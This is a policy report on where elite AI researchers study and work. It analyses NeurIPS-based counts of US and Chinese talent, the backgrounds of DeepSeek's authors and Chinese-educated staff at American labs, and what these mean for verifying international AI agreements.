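# Where AI researchers come from and work, and what that means for international AI agreements

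## What AI talent is and why it matters for AI agreements

AI talent is the policy term for the people whose skills go into making artificial intelligence systems. Governments and think tanks count these people much as they count chips or power stations, because the supply of them helps determine what a country can build. The United States and China have the most. By one measure, which samples the authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, 41 percent of elite researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34 percent in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

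Where AI researchers work affects whether countries can agree to manage or limit AI. A government considering slowing its own AI companies will ask whether a rival could continue, which depends partly on whether the rival has people able to do the work. An agreement that banned some kinds of research would also have to deal with who the researchers are, what they are working on, and whether anyone outside their country can tell.

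### Compute, data, algorithms and people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technical inputs to AI into compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text and images. Algorithms are the procedures that turn data into a working model, including the model's internal design and the method of training. During training, the chips run the algorithm over the data, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly at each step until its outputs become useful.

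Computing power, data and algorithms all depend on people, which is why people are not listed as a separate input. Engineers design the chips and keep thousands of them working as one machine. Workers label images, write sample answers and grade a model's replies. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the data-labelling market in 2023, with much of the work going to low-wage countries. Researchers invent the algorithms and run the experiments that test them.

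A small number of people can make the most difference when inventing algorithms. The usual example is the transformer, the network design underlying today's chatbots, which eight researchers published in 2017. Sastry and colleagues point out that earlier researchers could have used about as much data and compute as the transformer's inventors had, so the advance came from a new idea. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips and data. If a new training method needs half as many calculations to reach the same result, a laboratory that uses it can match a competitor that has twice as many chips but still uses the old method.

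Good researchers can therefore make up for some shortage of hardware, but probably not all of it, because finding a better method takes chips too. To test an idea, a researcher trains small models with and without the change, then repeats the comparison at a larger scale, where a promising idea may stop working.

Governments can also control some inputs much more easily than others. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders may be able to detect the data centre, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and inspectors can count them. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

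Governments can restrict researchers' movement by refusing visas or forbidding travel abroad. But what researchers know spreads easily through papers, conversations and job changes, and no government can take it back afterwards.

### Who counts as AI talent

Public debate uses the phrase "AI talent" for groups of very different sizes, often without saying which one it means.

The broadest definition of AI talent covers the whole AI workforce, meaning everyone who builds, adapts, sells or maintains AI systems, including engineers who connect chatbots to bank records and people who label images. The size of this workforce indicates fairly well how quickly a country can put AI to use, but it is a poor guide to whether the country could produce a new leading model.

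Published researchers are easier to count because their names and employers appear on their papers. The main studies of "top AI researchers" look at people whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference. More than 25,000 people wrote the papers accepted for 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment's shares of 41 and 34 percent come from a sample of them.

Far fewer people build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies make them. These people design the training runs, decide which small-scale results to trust, and know from experience what to do when an expensive run goes wrong. Their employers have good commercial reasons to keep much of that knowledge unpublished.

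These groups overlap, but none reliably represents another. The Carnegie Endowment describes NeurIPS authors as working on a broad range of problems, from making models more capable to making them smaller or cheaper to run. Some of them build frontier models, but many never will. Someone central to a frontier project may also have published nothing for years. So the claim that China has more AI talent than the United States can be true of published researchers but false or unknown for the people who build frontier models.

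The Carnegie Endowment describes the contest between leading models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent". That seems reasonable over a decade, since companies can hire the researchers who are publishing today. But who could build a frontier model next year depends more on who has already built one than on how many researchers companies could hire.

### Kinds of agreement

International agreements on AI also vary a great deal in what they ask of the parties, and the importance of researchers varies with them.

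The least demanding agreements set up channels for communication. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for AI incidents, without either country having to stop developing anything. The reasoning is that a malfunctioning AI system, or an attack by a private group, could look like a deliberate act by a government, and a quick call might clear it up. Both sides need people who understand the subject, and that has already been a problem once. After a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, calls that meeting a mismatch because the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

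Shared rules or standards go further because they describe how the parties should behave. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024 that involved nearly 100 countries, officials adopted a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, which holds that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Fortune (2024) reported that the blueprint is not legally binding and that China did not sign it. China's objection can't have been to the nuclear principle alone, because two months later Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle with Joe Biden, and the White House put it in a written statement (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*).

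Binding limits are the most demanding kind of agreement. A treaty might cap the compute used to train any single model. The strictest proposal is a halt agreement, which would stop the development of more capable general AI until it can be done safely. Researchers have already drafted the full text of one. A halt agreement could also ban certain AI research, regardless of who does it or what machine they use.

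All of these need participation, verification and enforcement, though in very different amounts. Participation means that the countries whose conduct could defeat an agreement's purpose join it. A holdout is a country that could develop the restricted technology but does not join. Verification is how one party gains justified confidence that another is complying. Enforcement is whatever penalizes or stops a breach.

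An incident channel needs only two willing governments. Each can test the line by calling, but neither can be sure that the other reports every incident, and a government that stays silent mainly risks losing the other's trust. A rule about human control is harder to check, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved the software's recommendation. A halt agreement is more difficult still, because one capable holdout could undo it and a party that cheated successfully might gain a large advantage. The others would therefore want strong proof of compliance before they gave anything up.

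Arms control shows how much can depend on that proof. As Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, the United States and the Soviet Union were divided in early 1963 over how many inspections a comprehensive nuclear test ban would allow on each side's soil every year. American negotiators wanted seven, and the Soviet side would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance, but did not ban underground tests.

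Proposals for verifying AI limits mostly start from chips because chips are relatively easy to monitor, as were the open-air nuclear tests banned by the 1963 treaty. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, physical limits on how many chips a developer can link together, and controls that would require several parties to approve a risky training run. They also note that these measures are weakened by better algorithms, which mean a fixed amount of compute yields more capability over time, and by some dangerous specialised models that need little compute. Researchers contribute to both problems because they develop the better algorithms.

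### US-China diplomacy in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. After Trump visited China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The details came with Xi's state visit to the United States in September, when the White House announced the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, named using Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting due by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders met again in November in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump told the summit that the United States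 opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026), while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC in a television interview that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By contrast, the White House had put the narrower agreement that Biden and Xi reached in 2024 into a written statement. Neither government had explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the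 G20 summit in Miami.

### The argument from talent

Counts of Chinese researchers often serve as the opening step of an argument about what other countries should do. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. China has many of the world's best AI researchers.
2. So China can build advanced AI whatever other countries do.
3. So either no AI agreement works without China, or China's rivals must race to stay ahead.

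Few people deny that China has many excellent researchers, but people disagree about which researchers count as the "best". A sceptic can accept every figure about conference authors and still object that they are the wrong group to count, because an agreement on frontier models depends on the people who can build them.

Supporters of chip controls argue that having skilled researchers is not enough to build advanced AI. Without enough compute, they say, those researchers will fall behind, so the countries that control the supply of chips keep some influence over what China can do. American policy in late 2026 rested partly on this view. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen talks, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese efforts to build a domestic chip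 industry were "probably many years behind". Others doubt that researchers are enough because they expect AI systems to take over much of the research, which would make the number of human researchers matter less and the number of chips matter more.

The phrase "whatever other countries do" is also ambiguous, because other countries could keep advancing or stop. The Carnegie Endowment describes a pattern in which an American company releases a frontier model every few months and a Chinese model with downloadable weights soon comes close to it. This is good evidence that China can follow closely behind a leader, but weaker evidence that it could keep advancing if the leader stopped, because a follower can learn from the leader's products and papers. The success of a halt agreement that left China out would depend on whether China could keep advancing without a leader to follow.

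People who accept that China can build advanced AI on its own disagree about what to do. Some favour racing because they doubt that China would join a serious agreement or keep to it, and they think the United States would be safer with a lead. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Berkowitz reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters. Advocates of restraint argue that China's strength is the reason to bring it into an agreement, and that a race would leave both countries with systems that neither can control.

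The two conclusions can be compatible, since someone can believe that no agreement works without China and also that the United States should race unless China joins. The case for racing also doesn't depend on China being able to build advanced AI on its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are years behind and still wants American companies to hold their lead. The main disagreement is over whether China would join an agreement and whether the other parties could tell if it was complying. A count of researchers can't settle the first question, but it has some bearing on the second, because inspectors have more people to consider when more people in a country are able to do forbidden research.

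## How researchers are counted and what the counts say about China

Most claims about China's share of the world's best AI researchers go back to one series of studies. MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, started the series in 2020 and updated it in 2023. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment took over the series and published a third edition in September 2026. All three editions use the same basic method, which is to identify researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, find out where each of them studied and now works, and calculate each country's share.

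### From accepted papers to national shares

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the procedure for the first two editions. MacroPolo picked papers at random from the conference's accepted papers and included every author on each one. The 2022 sample had 186 of the 2,671 accepted papers, with 867 authors. The 2019 sample had 175 papers, with 675 authors.

Staff then used LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to record each author's current employer and the university and country of their first degree and highest graduate degree (finished or under way). MacroPolo used the country of the first degree as a proxy for origin. It calculated the share of researchers working in China by dividing the number of authors working there by the total number in the sample. Each author counts equally, so a doctoral student who ran a few of the experiments counts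 as much as the professor who had the idea.

MacroPolo set rules for people who are hard to place. It counted Hong Kong as part of China and assigned an author with several employers to the one whose email address appears on the paper. For each job, it also recorded both the country where the person works and the country where the employer has its headquarters. Someone who works in the United States for Tencent, a Chinese company, counts towards the United States by location and China by headquarters.

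The career of the computer scientist He Kaiming shows how much these rules can matter. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article by Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment. At Microsoft he co-wrote a paper on training very deep networks that, by the journal Nature's tally, is the most cited of this century. While there, he would have counted towards China by location and the United States by headquarters. He now has a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which counts towards the United States by both measures, but he remains Chinese-origin because of his Tsinghua degree. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, counts as American-origin.

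The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, too many to look up by hand. The Carnegie team instead used OpenReview, the website that handles submissions to NeurIPS, where researchers enter their own career histories. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that AI coding tools helped process the data and that people checked the results. The team obtained full histories, from first degree to current employer, for 10,280 authors, or 40 percent of the total.

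### What changed between 2019 and 2025

The table compares the three editions. The 2019 figures come mainly from MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). The 2022 and 2025 shares come from the Carnegie Endowment, with the decimals from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
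| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| Working in the United States | nearly 60% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 10.6% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

In 2019, China employed about a sixth as many of these researchers as the United States, but by 2025 it employed more. Chinese universities were already the largest source of these researchers in 2019. By 2025, more than half of the researchers had earned their first degree in China, compared with 13 percent in the United States.

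The last row of the table is China's retention rate, the share of researchers with a Chinese first degree who now work in China. Multiplying it by the share of authors who studied in China gives the share of all authors who did both:

0.57 × 0.69 = 0.39, or about 39 percent.

Since 40.6 percent of all authors work in China, roughly 97 in every 100 elite researchers there also took their first degree there (between 95 and 98, allowing for rounding in the published figures). The same calculation for the United States, where the retention rate is 89 percent, gives 0.13 × 0.89, or just under 12 percent of all authors. That is about a third of the 34.2 percent who work in the United States. The other two thirds took their first degrees abroad, many of them in China.

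China has built its research workforce almost entirely from its own graduates. Its share of the world's elite researchers has grown since 2022 because a larger proportion of them graduated from Chinese universities and a larger proportion of those graduates were working in China. A second calculation shows how much each change contributed.

In 2022, 46 percent of all authors had Chinese degrees, and 57 percent of that group worked in China (the retention rate), so people who had both studied and worked there made up 26 percent of all authors. By 2025 they made up 39 percent, a rise of about 13 percentage points. Over the same period, the share with Chinese degrees rose to 57 percent. If the retention rate had not changed, that increase alone would have brought the figure to 32.5 percent (0.57 × 0.57), a rise of just over 6 points. That is about half of the actual rise, and higher retention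 accounts for the rest.

The split between retention and the share of Chinese graduates depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If the retention rate is raised first, the graduates account for about 58 percent of the rise, because each extra graduate then counts at the higher rate. "About half" is a fair summary of both versions. China would still have gained considerably if retention had not changed. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the higher retention to jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules.

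Chinese graduates' share of NeurIPS authors has risen. This could be because more people are able to do such work, or because more researchers from Chinese universities chose to send their papers to NeurIPS instead of elsewhere, and the figures can't separate the two.

The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States grew by half or more between 2022 and 2025, even though their share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. The 186 papers that MacroPolo sampled in 2022 had 4.7 authors each on average, which suggests about 12,500 authors across all the accepted papers, or fewer if some people wrote several. At most about 5,800 of them worked in the United States, compared with about 8,800 of the 25,677 authors in 2025. The number in China grew much faster, from at most about 3,400 to about 10,400.

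### The two sets of figures for 2022

When the 2022 edition came out, accounts reported that 42 percent of top researchers worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. MIT Technology Review (2024) also reported the Chinese figure. The Carnegie Endowment now gives 46 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China at the same conference.

The most likely explanation is the difference between counting by location and counting by headquarters. American companies run large laboratories abroad, including in China, so counting by headquarters should raise the American share and lower the Chinese one, which is how the newer figures differ from the older ones. But this is an inference, and it may be incomplete. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the share of authors with Chinese first degrees at 47 percent, while the Carnegie Endowment now puts it at 46 percent.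 That figure doesn't depend on employers, so either the two organisations rounded differently or the Carnegie team also cleaned or recoded some of the older data.

The choice changes the size of the shift more than its direction. Starting from 42 percent, the American share fell by about 8 points in three years instead of 12. China's share rose by about 13 points either way.

### How certain is China's lead?

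Any sample can differ from the whole by chance. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95 percent margin of error on a share p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest when the share is one half. It is then about 3.8 percentage points with 675 people and about 1 point with 10,000.

That formula assumes that each person was drawn independently, but MacroPolo drew papers, and co-authors often work in the same building. If a paper's first author is in Beijing, the next three probably are too, so the sample of 675 people contains less information than 675 people picked separately would. If all co-authors worked in the same country, each paper would count as one draw, and 175 papers would give a margin of about 7.4 points. The true margin is between 3.8 and 7.4 points. MacroPolo cautiously reported 7 points, close to what the formula gives for the number of papers.

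Even with a margin of error of 7 points, the United States was clearly far ahead in 2019 and still ahead in 2022. China's lead in 2025 is smaller, at 6.4 points, but the sample is much larger. The margin of error for the gap between two shares is wider than for either share alone. For this gap, it is about 1.7 points if the authors are independent, or about 3.5 points if the sample is only as informative as one with a single author per paper. China's lead exceeds both margins, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

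A bigger worry is that the authors the Carnegie team could trace, those with complete career histories on OpenReview, may differ from the rest. If researchers in China fill in their profiles more carefully than those in the United States, the study will overstate China's share, and a larger sample would not fix this. The bias would have to be fairly large to reverse the result. China leads by 6.4 percentage points among the 40 percent of authors whom the team traced, so the United States would have to lead by a little over 4 points among everyone else for the two countries to be level overall.

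That is possible, and an analysis of NeurIPS authors by The Economist suggests some caution. It found that half of the researchers at the 2025 conference had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the 2025 figure as 51 percent and adds that nine of the ten universities with the most graduates among the authors were Chinese, with Tsinghua accounting for 4 percent of authors and MIT, the leading American university, for 1 percent.

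The two analyses agree about 2019 but differ by 6 percentage points for 2025. Chance error in a sample of 10,000 is too small to explain the difference, so either The Economist used a much smaller sample or the two teams traced different kinds of people. The difference affects how China compares with the United States. If 51 percent of authors studied in China and 69 percent of them stayed, those who stayed would make up only 35 percent of all authors, and China might be roughly level with the United States instead of ahead. China's gain since 2019 would still be large.

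Whether a study counts Hong Kong as part of China matters about as much. The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) describes a count of papers at another global AI conference, in which the United States had about 32 percent, Hong Kong alone had 7.7 percent, and mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half. If Hong Kong's share of NeurIPS authors is anything like that, moving it out of the Chinese total would erase the 6.4-point lead. It makes sense to include Hong Kong when considering international agreements, since Beijing conducts its foreign affairs, but a reader comparing two studies needs to know whether both include it.

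Counting every accepted paper avoids the problem of missing career histories, because it uses only the employer printed on the paper. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed all the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 this way and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports the same project's ranking of employers, with Tsinghua first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Carnegie Endowment ranks Peking University first, a position Google held in 2022. These rankings are consistent with a strong Chinese presence, but a ranking of individual institutions can't show which country has more researchers in total.

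### Why other counts give different answers

Counts that extend beyond NeurIPS vary far more. Some put China several times ahead of the United States and others put the United States first, mostly because they include different people.

The counts that put China furthest ahead come from Digital Science, a research technology company that runs the publications database Dimensions. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives the company's count of 30,000 active AI researchers in China, based on data up to 2024. 凤凰网 quotes newer Digital Science figures of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States, a ratio of more than three to one. The NeurIPS studies find China ahead by about a fifth.

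The ratio is plausible for what Digital Science measures. Dimensions covers the research literature broadly, so its count can include people who publish in journals that few leading AI researchers read. China has a great many of those people. Ellis reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024. The count is a good guide to how broad China's research base is, but it shows little about how the best researchers are distributed. The jump from 30,000 to 51,000 between two reports little more than a year apart is also too big to be all new people. Digital Science has probably changed its definition of an active researcher or of an AI paper, so the two totals can't be used to show a trend.

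An investment office of the UN Industrial Development Organization and Dongbi Data, a company in Shenzhen, reached the opposite result in a joint report. They analysed 96,961 papers from 2015 to 2024 and counted more than 63,000 AI researchers in the United States and 52,000 in China, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

Two choices in the report favor the United States. The report counts only publications classed as high-level, which leaves out much of the work that Digital Science includes. It also covers a whole decade. By its count, China had fewer than 10,000 AI researchers at the start of that decade, and a total that reaches back to 2015 includes people who published when the United States was well ahead and may have stopped since. NeurIPS 2025 covers a single year at the end of China's rise, so both results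 can be right.

In the same report's list of 100 leading researchers, 50 work in China and only 20 in the United States (Peng, *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*). This headline finding seems to contradict the report's own total. The ranking is based on both how many papers each person published and how often others cited them, so it favours people who publish a lot. Over the whole decade, 35,117 American papers collected 2.28 million citations, or about 65 each, while China's 31,694 papers collected about 30 each. Some of that gap may be due to age, since more of China's papers are recent and have had less time to collect citations.

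The claim that the United States has the most AI talent also appears in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Its chapter on research, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), counts 220,520 "AI authors and inventors" in the United States and 50,460 in India, which is second. The US total is so high because it includes people who release datasets and models as well as those who publish research. But the company that supplied the data identifies talent only outside China, so the figure cannot show whether the United States is ahead of China. Stanford HAI's web summary describes the United States as home to more AI talent than any other country without mentioning this limitation.

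Counts of papers vary for similar reasons. Digital Science found about 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024, and Stanford HAI found about 258,000, so the two clearly define an AI paper differently. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8 percent of the publications it counted to China. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives mainland China nearly 36 percent for 2025.

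Much of that gap comes from papers whose authors' countries are unknown. They make up 39 percent of Stanford HAI's total, and leaving them out would raise China's share to about 29 percent. Hung's shares cover only papers with a known affiliation, about 51 percent of the AI papers in the database. Hung also uses a narrower definition of AI and divides credit for each paper among its authors, while Stanford HAI gives full credit to every country involved. Because so much data is missing, neither percentage is precise, but both put China well ahead of the United States in the number of papers.

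### Are NeurIPS authors the best researchers?

The Carnegie Endowment calls NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field. Acceptance is a meaningful sign of quality, because reviewers, who mostly don't know who wrote a paper, reject about three quarters of submissions. MacroPolo preferred this test to counting citations. Citation counts can mislead, since survey articles collect many citations for summarising other people's work, and some groups of researchers cite one another to raise their totals. MacroPolo also noted that China's share tends to be substantially larger in studies based on citations, especially those that set a low bar and cover more than 100,000 papers. This is consistent with the large Chinese leads in the broadest databases.

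But more than 25,000 people is a very large group to call an elite. NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, while its acceptance rate changed little, from 21.6 percent in 2019 to 25.7 percent in 2022 and, on KrASIA's figures, about 24.5 percent in 2025. The conference has therefore been accepting a similar share of a much larger field. If the number of exceptional researchers has grown more slowly than the field, they are now a smaller part of the sample, and the country shares increasingly describe competent researchers in general.

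The United States has done better in narrower counts. At the 2018 conference, according to MacroPolo (2019), researchers born in China did about 9 percent of the most elite work, a much smaller share than they had of the wider upper tier. For 2022, MacroPolo traced all 955 authors of the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 percent of submissions, so this result has no sampling error. It found that the United States was "far and away the leading destination" for them. China has gained quickly since then, so these results may no longer hold.

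More recent evidence shows that the United States and China are close even in the most-cited papers, where the United States had a clear lead in 2021. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, Stanford HAI found 46 with an author in the United States and 41 with an author in China, compared with 64 and 33 for 2021. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and the list can still change as citations accumulate. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. MacroPolo includes Hong Kong in China, and under that rule China would lead if at least six of those 15 papers had no author on the mainland.

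These tests all rely on published papers, so they miss the people who build frontier models without publishing. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Yet industry built more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025.

Publication counts probably make the United States look weaker than it is. Hung suggests that the American share of publications has fallen partly because researchers are leaving universities for company laboratories, whose work is less likely to appear in public databases. Stanford HAI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts about how they train their most resource-intensive systems. Chinese companies keep secrets too, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

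## Who builds the leading AI models

Outsiders know much less about the people who build frontier models than about conference authors, because AI companies rarely publish lists of their staff. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, is a partial exception because it publishes papers about its models and credits long lists of contributors, including the people who labelled the data. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek's author lists have since become the main evidence about who works at a leading Chinese laboratory.

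### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, published their update, which adds two later papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
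| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

In both editions, slightly more than half of the authors with known affiliations had never been based outside China. The share hardly changed even though the list grew by 133 people.

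The career histories come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that records which institutions people belonged to when they published. Someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there could therefore look as if they had never left China. The update also has no affiliations for 85 of the 356 authors. The share who never left would be 41 percent if all 85 had worked abroad and 65 percent if none had.

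Many Chinese names also look identical in Latin letters, so the catalogue can merge two people's records. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list for DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas. Several of these entries probably belong to other people with the same names, although some AI researchers do work with hospitals. Such mistakes make the authors look more international than they are. They may also help explain why the 80 authors with American ties have the most citations, at 4,108 each on average, since a merged record can add both an American job and a second person's citations.

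The author lists also include people who are not researchers. Of the 197 people credited on the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. The 31 people who appear on every paper are a better guide to who designs the models, because nearly all of them work in research and engineering.

This core team seems to have more foreign experience than DeepSeek's authors as a whole. In the first edition, 14 of the 28 core members with known affiliations had only ever been at Chinese institutions, compared with 10 of 31 in the update. The two counts almost certainly cover the same people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Some may have taken positions abroad in between, but more likely the catalogue's records changed, which is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

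Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China" and says that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI. The Economist found some support for the first claim: none of R1's 18 core contributors held a foreign degree. The second claim goes too far if the catalogue is even roughly right, because it lists Daya Guo, one of the 18, with positions at an American university and at Microsoft's research laboratory in Britain. A researcher can spend a year abroad as a visitor or an intern without taking a degree there.

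The rise in median citations from 249 to 681 is weaker evidence than it looks, because every author of a paper is credited with all of its citations. Other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers heavily, which raised the totals of everyone listed as an author at once. The Hoover Institution acknowledges that this explains part of the rise.

Zegart and Johnston also used citation counts to challenge press accounts of DeepSeek as a team of novices. They found a median of 501 citations for DeepSeek's core team and 338 for the 265 people listed on OpenAI's o1 report. However, a core team should be compared with another core team, and DeepSeek's full list had a lower median than OpenAI's. The comparison still shows that DeepSeek's researchers had respectable publication records before R1 made them famous.

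### Why the DeepSeek study can't measure return rates

The Hoover Institution's update says that most of the DeepSeek authors who trained in the United States returned home, and concludes that American institutions "train researchers who leave". A list of DeepSeek's authors can't support that conclusion about Chinese researchers in the United States generally, because most of those who stayed in America would never appear on the list.

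To measure how many Chinese researchers return home after training in the United States, a study has to start with people who were in the United States and find out where they went. A study that starts with a Chinese lab's papers misses most of those who stayed. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, then 900 stay and 100 go home. DeepSeek hires 20 of those who went home and credits two collaborators who are still in America. A study of its papers would find 22 American-trained authors, 20 of whom returned, and might report a return rate of 91 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later.

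The update found that people who spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there, but this result also comes from very few people, since only 13 authors had spent five years or more in the country. The phrase "trained in the United States" can also overstate how much training someone received there. In the first edition, 31 of the 49 authors with American ties had spent just one year in the country.

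DeepSeek's author lists show that a Chinese company can staff a leading laboratory largely with people who have never worked abroad. But DeepSeek is no longer the only strong Chinese developer. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were producing models close to the best in China. Nobody has traced the staff of most of these companies in the same detail, so DeepSeek's mix of backgrounds may not be typical.

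### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

People who argue that American AI also depends on Chinese talent often say that half of Meta's first "superintelligence" team came from China and that 15 percent of the people behind OpenAI's GPT-5 have a degree from a Chinese institution. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) repeated both figures in November 2026 in its summary of Damien Ma's article. The evidence for the GPT-5 figure is much stronger than the evidence for the Meta one.

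The Meta figure comes from a post on X in July 2025. According to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, the post shared a spreadsheet of 44 team members and attributed it to an anonymous Meta employee. The post's summary doesn't say whether "from China" refers to birth, citizenship or education. The Economist wrote that half of the people on the leaked list "were described as" being from China, but later accounts tend to drop the qualification.

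The evidence is firmer for a smaller group, the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named as joining the laboratory when he announced it in June 2025. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that seven of them were born in China, according to a memo seen by The New York Times. All 11 were immigrants who had been educated in other countries.

Seven of 11 is 64 percent, which makes the leaked figure of half more believable. But these were prominent recruits whom Zuckerberg chose to announce, so they may not resemble the rest of the team. The memo also counts people by birthplace, while most of the talent studies use where they earned their first degrees. Both Meta figures are from mid-2025 and may no longer hold, because the team soon changed. By September 2025 its core group had about 50 members, and one researcher had already returned to OpenAI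 after less than a month, according to Fortune (2025).

The Economist analyzed 483 people whom OpenAI credited as contributors to GPT-5 and found that 15 percent, or about 72, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. This is a count of a known list, but the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. If a third of the contributors had jobs like these and none of that third had a Chinese degree, the share among technical staff would be about 22 percent. The 15 percent figure also leaves out people who grew up in China but earned all their degrees abroad.

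Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2025, The Economist found that about 35 percent had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. The difference from OpenAI's 15 percent may be partly due to universities, which employ many foreign doctoral students who publish at conferences. (The NeurIPS analysis covered almost 4,000 authors of 600 randomly chosen papers. It put 37 percent of authors in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones, a slightly smaller Chinese lead than the Carnegie Endowment found.)

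The evidence is good enough to say that researchers from China have important roles at Meta and OpenAI, but not to reliably estimate their share at American frontier laboratories as a whole. Neither figure covers Anthropic or Google.

### Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI

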